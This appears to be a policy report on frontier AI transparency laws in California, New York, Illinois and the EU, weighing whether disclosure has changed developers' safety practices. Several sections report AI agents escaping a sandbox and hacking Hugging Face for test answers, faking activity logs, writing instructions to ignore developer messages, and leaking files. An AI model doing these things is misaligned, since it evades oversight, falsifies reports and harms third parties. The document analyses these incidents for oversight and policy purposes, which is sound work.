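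A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.) A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

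The law lists topics for the framework but sets no standard for any of them. According to the committee's analysis, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks, so a framework with weak safeguards can comply. But a large developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law, which makes published promises enforceable and gives developers a reason to keep them vague. A developer can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

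Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include all this in a system card, which many already publish with a new model.

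Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. They don't need to publish a transparency report for a model that only their own staff use, because the duty begins when they make the model available to others.

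### What only officials see

Developers often run more advanced models internally than they have released, sometimes with fewer safeguards, as Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the public can't obtain the summaries through a records request.

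All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can report incidents too. The law defines four kinds:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or tampering with them or stealing them, that "results in death or bodily injury".
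2. Any "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Any "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
4. Behaviour in which a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three headings require actual harm. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer has nothing to report under the first heading until someone gets hurt. Only the fourth heading covers near misses, and it has several conditions.

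A break-in in July 2026 shows how much those conditions matter. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents, most of them running an unreleased research model. According to Narayan, the agents found a way to communicate with one another, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A break-in like this, with no deaths or injuries, could qualify only under the fourth heading. That would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI itself, whether the test was designed to elicit such behaviour, and whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer judges all of these questions first, and reasonable people could disagree about each.

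Incident reports are also exempt from records requests. From January 2027, the emergency office must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about incidents. Because the report won't name developers, journalists won't be able to use it to rank them by incidents, as they ranked factories by toxic releases.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 gives no agency the power to inspect a developer or test its models, so officials depend heavily on insiders to learn that a developer has broken its framework. The law lets employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic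 risk. The company may not punish them or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and brief their directors on its reports every quarter.

These protections don't extend to contractors, whom legislators removed from an earlier version. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Even for the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier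 developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under it.

### New York and Illinois

According to Dunne (2026), the three state laws appear coordinated and share definitions and core duties, with New York adding an oversight office and Illinois adding an audit. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

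The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

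Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices every year (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). California legislators had removed a similar duty from SB 53 a year earlier.

Such an audit can show whether a developer kept the promises in its framework, but not necessarily whether those promises were adequate, because developers still write their own frameworks. Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

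### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate models below that level case by case, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains.

Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the Act still binds developers that don't sign, and they must show compliance in some other way. Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and, for each model, a report of its risk assessment and test results. The developer publishes summaries of these documents only where that is necessary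 to assess or reduce systemic risk. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their frameworks in full, apart from redactions.

The Code also goes further on outside checks. Signatories must have independent evaluators test their models, unless they have searched and found nobody qualified, or the model is at least as safe as one already on the market that has been through the process. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, even if nobody has been hurt, and ten days to report a death.

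The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Training data

Two laws require developers to publish information about the data they train on. One of them, the AI Act, requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of that data on a standard template. The summary lists the main public datasets and the websites that supplied the most material, and gives the amount of data in very broad ranges. The AI Office can check that a summary meets the requirements, but it doesn't examine the training data work by work.

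California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, applies to generative AI systems that the public in California can use, with no minimum for revenue or computing power. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites, including its sources, the rough number of data points, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. The law names no agency to check the summaries and sets no penalty of its own.

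These ranges are the closest thing to a standard figure in any of the compulsory public documents. They measure what went into a model, which is weak evidence of how dangerous it is. The table summarizes the main duties.

| Document | Who sees it | Number or narrative | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, California | Public, with redactions | Narrative | None required |
| Safety framework, Illinois | Public | Narrative | Yearly audit of safety practices |
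| Transparency report, California | Public, with redactions | Narrative, with any test results the developer includes | None required, but large developers must disclose outside evaluators' role |
| Internal-use risk summary, California | Emergency office | Narrative | None required |
| Incident report, California | Emergency office; anonymous yearly report from 2027 | Narrative | Emergency office reviews it |
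| Incident report, New York (from 2027) | State oversight office | Narrative | Oversight office |
| Framework and model report, EU Code | AI Office; summaries for the public where necessary | Narrative and test results | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; Commission can test models |
| Training-data summary, EU | Public | Narrative and broad ranges | AI Office, but not work by work |
| Training-data summary, California | Public | Narrative and rough counts | None required |

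### California's new audit laws

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that create a system for auditing AI without requiring frontier developers to use it. SB 813 sets criteria for the state to designate independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. From January 2029 only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which Xinhua describes as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian standard while national and international ones were still being developed.

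Newsom described the laws as the first in the nation. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with a system for recognising AI auditors, after Connecticut and Virginia. Illinois's law instead requires developers to undergo an audit.

On 18 September Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which required the Government Operations Agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 2027. The order also gave the agency until mid-November to advise on stronger rules, such as placing auditors inside developers' laboratories and having outsiders verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Newsom also asked whether the definition of a critical safety incident should cover the recent cases in which developers lost control of their models, which suggests he doubted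 that it already did.

The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they would have the state set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 included audits and a shutdown capability.

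None of this is law yet. On 1 December Newsom said four legislators had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before the bills passed. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has called the recommendations "a starting point that I will build on" (Wolffe 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*).

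### Could federal law override the states?

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, but as of early December 2026 it had not done so for these three. In December 2025, President Trump warned states not to regulate AI and ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that six months after the order, states were passing more AI laws while Congress had stalled.

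The most detailed federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. According to LawAI, it would impose transparency and incident-reporting duties like those in California and New York, and set up a system of independent audits under the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Accounts of what the draft would do to state laws conflict. ArcaMax reports that for three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that it would leave the California and Illinois safety laws in place, along with rules on advertising and chatbots. The wording that ArcaMax quotes is better evidence. That wording could plausibly leave advertising rules in place, but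 California's SB 53 regulates how developers manage risk while they build models, so the draft would probably override at least part of that law.

That month OpenAI made a similar proposal, to write the three states' laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Developers would keep roughly the same duties, but California could no longer add to them. In late September, however, executives of leading AI companies met Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, WilmerHale reports.

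Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may already let developers follow a federal incident reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. The federal rule can qualify even if it doesn't require developers to report anything to California.

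## Have AI transparency laws changed what developers do?

Transparency laws have led AI developers to publish some documents that they probably would not have published otherwise. There is no good evidence yet that the laws have made developers build or test their models more safely. California's two laws took effect only in January 2026, so the record is short and consists mainly of early responses to the training-data law, one study of how developers revise their safety frameworks, and two disputes about OpenAI.

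### Training-data summaries

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. Shen and colleagues looked at the first responses soon after the law took effect. OpenAI posted a short document describing its sources in general terms, such as publicly available data, data from partners and synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged that the datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic's summary was the most detailed and tried to cover every item in the law. Shen and colleagues concluded that none of the three was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data, or to change how developers use data.

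They attribute this to three gaps. The first, a specification gap, is the difference between a law's purpose and the disclosures it requires. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book needs to be able to search the training data for it. AB 2013 only requires the developer to state whether the datasets include any copyrighted material, and the largest datasets often do. The bill originally required "a description" of the data, but legislators reduced this to "a high-level summary" after industry groups objected.

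AB 2013 leaves an enforcement gap because it names no agency to make developers comply or to check what they publish. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to rely on the Unfair Competition Law, a general ban on unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to using particular books could face a much more expensive copyright suit, so it may be cheaper to write a vague summary and risk the penalty. Outsiders would struggle to prove a summary false, because a model can learn from a text without reproducing it.

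An impact gap remains even if the disclosures are specific and true. Most people can't judge a long list of data sources, and those who can have few alternatives, since most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get. Developers can also comply in ways that tell readers little. After American food makers had to declare sesame as an allergen, more of them listed it, because they are less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. Google's acknowledgement that its data may include copyrighted works is similarly uninformative, because it is true whatever the data contain.

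The three gaps explain well why the summaries are vague. But Shen and colleagues argue largely from older disclosure laws, and they did not measure whether any developer had changed the data it uses.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. The case has since gone to appeal, where the Open Markets Institute, a research and advocacy group, has joined a brief in the law's defence.

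### The fall in the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they publish about their models, including training data, computing power, safety tests and use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. That is close to the average of 37 in 2023, the index's first year.

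Part of this fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers rewrote many of the 100 criteria for 2025 and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, instead of relying on reports the companies had prepared.

The new companies can't account for all of the decline, because several developers that appeared in both years lost points: Amazon 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Those losses could still reflect stricter criteria. The clearest evidence of a real decline is that a developer stopped publishing information it had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was among the top scorers.

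The 2025 scores predate both of California's laws, so they are a baseline and can't show whether those laws worked. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that had not, mostly because they published more on topics such as usage policies. Companies that were already more open may also have been more willing to sign.

The index's public scores seem to have led developers to disclose more, even without a legal duty. For the 2024 edition, developers were asked to submit their own reports, and on average they published new information on 16.6 of the 100 criteria. The average score fell a year later under new criteria.

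### How developers revise their safety frameworks

A safety framework is a promise to the public only if readers can tell when the developer changes it. California requires large developers to publish the revised framework and their reasons within 30 days of a material change, and the EU's Code requires signatories to send the AI Office a changelog. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much a reader could learn about each change from the developer's own account of it.

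Twelve developers published frameworks after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and Zhu collected every retrievable public version. Zhu then traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven of the developers, and counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the developer, what the developer would disclose, or what followed from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" counted, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength did not.

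For each material change, Zhu checked whether the developer's changelog or announcement had identified it. Three examples show how the grading worked:

- **Identified:** Meta's changelog stated that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partly identified:** Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI that substantially speeds up AI progress, "e.g. 2x". It dropped the number, and its announcement said only that it had "sharpened" such definitions.
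- **Not identified:** OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access to its models. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

The strict measure counts partly identified changes as unidentified, and the lenient measure counts them as identified. Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 of its framework involved 86 material changes, of which its account partly identified 31 and left out 27:

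strict rate = (27 + 31) ÷ 86 = 67%

lenient rate = 27 ÷ 86 = 31%

Across the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, developers failed to identify 64 percent of material changes on the strict measure and 30 percent on the lenient one. The other four revisions were xAI's, and Zhu found no account of any. Counting xAI's 88 changes as unidentified would raise the rates to 71 and 43 percent.

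The rates also leave out five Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, a marked-up copy of the document. Including these revisions would lower the rates, because a redline shows every change. The effect might be small, since the one redlined revision that Zhu traced contained only five material changes.

Most changes to existing commitments loosened them. Of 306 such changes, 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Developers also added 173 new commitments. If those are counted, the 230 changes make up just under half of all material changes.

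On the strict measure, developers failed to identify 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. Developers therefore seem to have mentioned weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but more vaguely. Zhu draws no conclusion about whether anyone meant to hide the weakenings.

The table shows each revision with an account, plus the one that xAI made in 2026.

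| Revision | New version out | Material changes | Unidentified, strict | Unidentified, lenient | Weakenings among changes to existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Before 2026 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Before 2026 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Before 2026 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
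| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 2026 | 44 | No account | No account | 71% |

The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67 percent for the five after it. This comparison is weak because the two groups of revisions come mostly from different companies. Only two developers are in both groups, and Anthropic's rate rose by 11 points while Google DeepMind's fell by 27. There is no sign that the law made revisions easier to follow, but eight revisions are too few to rule out a real effect.

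Across all twelve revisions, the share of weakenings fell from 78 percent before the law to 72 percent after it, although one might also expect the law to make developers weaken their frameworks, since it penalises them for breaking their own promises.

xAI's revision of June 2026 raises a question about compliance, because California's law requires large developers to publish reasons for a material modification. Zhu doesn't allege a violation, and the law does not define "material modification".

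The study's main weakness is that a language model did much of the coding. Claude made the first pass through all 710 commitments, and Zhu then reviewed the disputed ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the developers in the study. No other person coded the changes independently, and the other checks also used Claude models. Two of those models recoded a sample of 50 and agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on their direction. They agreed with Zhu much less on whether the developer had identified a change.

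The lenient rate depends heavily on these judgements. When Zhu re-examined the disputed codes, it fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The strict rate is therefore more dependable, but it was 49 percent when Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments.

The study has no comparison group either. Nobody has measured the same thing for, say, banks' risk policies, so it is unclear whether 64 percent is unusually high. The study also covers only what developers promise. A developer can weaken a commitment without changing what it does, or keep the wording and ignore it.

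### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The first public test of whether California's law can make a developer follow its own framework came in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework requires at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

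OpenAI denied breaking the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

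OpenAI said the model had not shown long-range autonomy, but also said it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for working autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

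The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a promise that a developer wrote for itself. OpenAI drafted the requirement, decided what it meant and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. Its explanation of the wording would have been more convincing if it had come before the release. But the Midas Project could make its allegation only because the framework and the safety report were public. OpenAI had published such documents before any law required them.

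The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to a test they were taking. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

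Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already concluded, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, that the break-in was arguably not a critical safety incident under the law's definition. Since nobody was hurt, only the fourth category, deceptive behaviour by a model, could apply, and the break-in had to meet every part of it to qualify.

One criterion is whether the model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring. The agents got past the restrictions on them and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had also tried to hide this or had simply used every means available. Deception became easier to show in late August, when the research group METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Snow gave his view before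 that report.

This part of the law applies only "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were taking part in an evaluation, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats this as enough to exclude the event. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, and there is no sign that it meant to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, because the exception covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior".

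**"In a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"** is the condition Arnold and Llerena consider hardest to meet. The break-in did limited financial harm, far less than the law counts as a catastrophe. Most improvements in a model's abilities also raise the risk somewhat, so being better at hacking isn't enough by itself. The argument that the condition was met is that the agents did, on a small scale, two of the things the law associates with catastrophes. They escaped their developer's control and attacked another organisation without a person directing them.

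The event could plausibly have qualified, but a developer could reasonably have decided not to report it. Snow's statement is an official's opinion and would not bind a court. Arnold and Llerena object mainly to the rule's design, because a developer has to decide whether a model was deceptive and what its behaviour implies about future disasters before knowing whether to report, even though reports are supposed to help officials answer such questions.

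Officials might have learned little even from a compulsory report, since the law requires not much more than the date and a short description. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed much more and let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate. But it limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

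Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents shortly after OpenAI did, also without being legally required to. But voluntary disclosure was incomplete. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI's agents to an earlier attack on a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

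### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and supported SB 53 only after he signed it.

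The request went beyond disclosure, because a duty to monitor models regulates what developers do. But OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, which exposed five customer datasets, but apparently not an attack on the developer's own systems, even though OpenAI's agents had also compromised parts of its research infrastructure.

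Critics questioned OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, arguing that the changes could protect OpenAI by raising costs for smaller rivals, though he thought the extra protections might be necessary. OpenAI itself had told Newsom a year earlier that new companies often can't afford to comply. However, most of SB 53's duties apply only to large developers, so Kimura's objection matters mainly if legislators also extend the law to smaller ones.

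The legislative session was nearly over when OpenAI made its request, and it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November, but SB 53 does not appear to be the basis of the case. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful" practice, so a breach of SB 53 could still support part of the case.

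The complaint overlaps with what SB 53 prohibits. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies, and SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk and breaches of a published framework. Bonta may have preferred the older law because it doesn't require him to show any link to a catastrophe. It also lets him ask for restitution and for any profits from the alleged violations. Its penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant is much smaller than SB 53 allows, though a court could count many violations.

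OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

The investigation has already produced information that the disclosure law did not. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, so even subpoenas may not have given officials complete information.

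Other states have had to ask for more information about the break-in, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 that demanded it.

Neither the lawsuit nor the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had led to any reported penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026.

### Has any safety practice changed?

Neither Zhu, nor Shen and colleagues, nor the coverage of the OpenAI cases documents a safety practice that a developer improved because it had a duty to disclose. The closest thing to a documented effect is a weakened commitment. In its first framework, Microsoft promised a discussion every six months of how to improve the document. In the 2026 version, it promises one at least every twelve months, and it explains in the changelog that it adjusted the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". The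 EU's Code requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least once every twelve months, so Microsoft may have relaxed its own promise to match the legal minimum.

Anthropic's response to the law is easier to trace, but it consists of a document. In December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Parts follow the law's wording almost exactly, and it includes an itemised changelog, which the law doesn't require. By July 2026 Anthropic had published four versions and withdrawn the first three, so readers could see the list of changes but could not check it against the earlier texts.

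OpenAI did change its practices after the Hugging Face break-in. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it planned to release, and it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It also began to build more isolated test environments, restrict internet access further and add monitoring. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

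These are the kinds of change a disclosure law is meant to encourage, but SB 53 did not make the break-in public. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it, and OpenAI then chose to explain its part. Publicity may have pushed OpenAI to do more than it would have after a private warning, but OpenAI might have made the same changes anyway because its test environment had failed.

Some effects could be invisible to outsiders. Large developers send California confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI, and a manager who has to sign one may fix a problem before signing. Judging by the older laws, it is also too early to expect published evidence. The first American drinking-water reports came out in 1999, but Bennear and Olmstead did not publish their estimate of the reports' effect until 2008. They also had official records of violations from well before the law.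 There is no comparable public record of how often AI developers lost control of their models before 2026.

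## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI, and what should a rule require?

The older cases suggest six conditions that help a disclosure law change what producers do: a number readers can compare, a hazard frequent enough to measure, an affordable fix, users who can hurt the firm, a credible threat of stricter rules, and a check on accuracy. A law can work without meeting all six. Drinking-water suppliers, for example, improved even though their customers couldn't switch suppliers. Frontier AI is weakest on comparable numbers and accuracy checks, and lawmakers can do more about these two conditions than about the other four.

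### A number that readers can compare

Safety frameworks are mostly prose, so nobody can use them to rank developers the way journalists ranked factories by pounds of chemicals. Developers do publish test results, but they choose the tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time when it ran without the released product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

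Anyone can understand that figure, but it compares two models from one company, so it can't help a buyer choose between OpenAI and a rival. A test written in response to one incident may also mainly show that the developer has fixed what caused it.

Developers' incident counts won't be comparable until a rule defines what counts as one incident. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models. In one, an unreleased model's summaries of its own work included instructions it had written to ignore developer messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*) and treated them as one incident, but another developer might have counted each summary separately.

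Shoppers can compare the trans fat in different foods because regulators defined how to measure and report it. Regulators could do the same for AI. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests several measures, such as the share of a developer's internal computing that goes to the models its staff use for sensitive work.

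### A hazard frequent enough to measure

Catastrophes are too rare for us to judge a disclosure law by counting them. If the chance of one is 1 percent a year and a law halves it, the chance of ten years without one rises from about 90 to 95 percent. The most likely result is therefore no catastrophe in ten years, whether or not the law works.

Near misses are much more common. OpenAI told California's investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing. The six reports from September describe models that invented missing data, uploaded files to public websites and searched for other people's leaked access keys.

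But the number of known incidents depends on how hard people look. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between an incident and a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it, and then the people who run the database must find the report and judge it relevant. If each filter let through 80 percent of cases, the database would contain only 26 percent of incidents (0.8⁶). Dramatic incidents also pass through real filters more easily than slow or diffuse ones.

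*Deviant Machines* (2026) borrows criminology's term "dark figure" for incidents that are never recorded. For example, a dataset from the research group Transluce moved the earliest known agent activity back from May to March, and possibly to November 2025.

A developer that looks harder will therefore report more incidents, just as hospitals that recorded their mistakes honestly could look worse than others. To be fair to such a developer, a rule would have to publish the count alongside monitoring coverage, the share of model activity that the developer checks. Here are two invented developers:

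| | Activity monitored | Incidents found | Estimated incidents in all activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 90% | 45 | 50 |
| Developer B | 20% | 20 | 100 |

Developer B reports fewer than half as many incidents as Developer A but probably has twice as many. This estimate assumes that models behave the same whether or not they are monitored. B's estimated total of 100 incidents is too high if B checks its riskiest work first, and too low if its models misbehave more when unmonitored.

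Nobody has shown that a developer with fewer near misses is less likely to cause a catastrophe. Restaurant grading had the same weakness. Inspection scores rose, but it remained uncertain whether higher scores meant fewer outbreaks.

### A fix the developer can afford

Many food makers could replace hydrogenated oil without customers noticing. AI developers cannot do the same with a dangerous capability, because the skills a model needs to find and repair a software flaw are close to those it needs to exploit one. Removing the capability would make the product worse, so disclosure alone is unlikely to persuade a developer to do it.

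Safety practices are more promising because some require only a short delay. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the alignment of its Claude Mythos Preview model before using it widely inside the company. The company also plans an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

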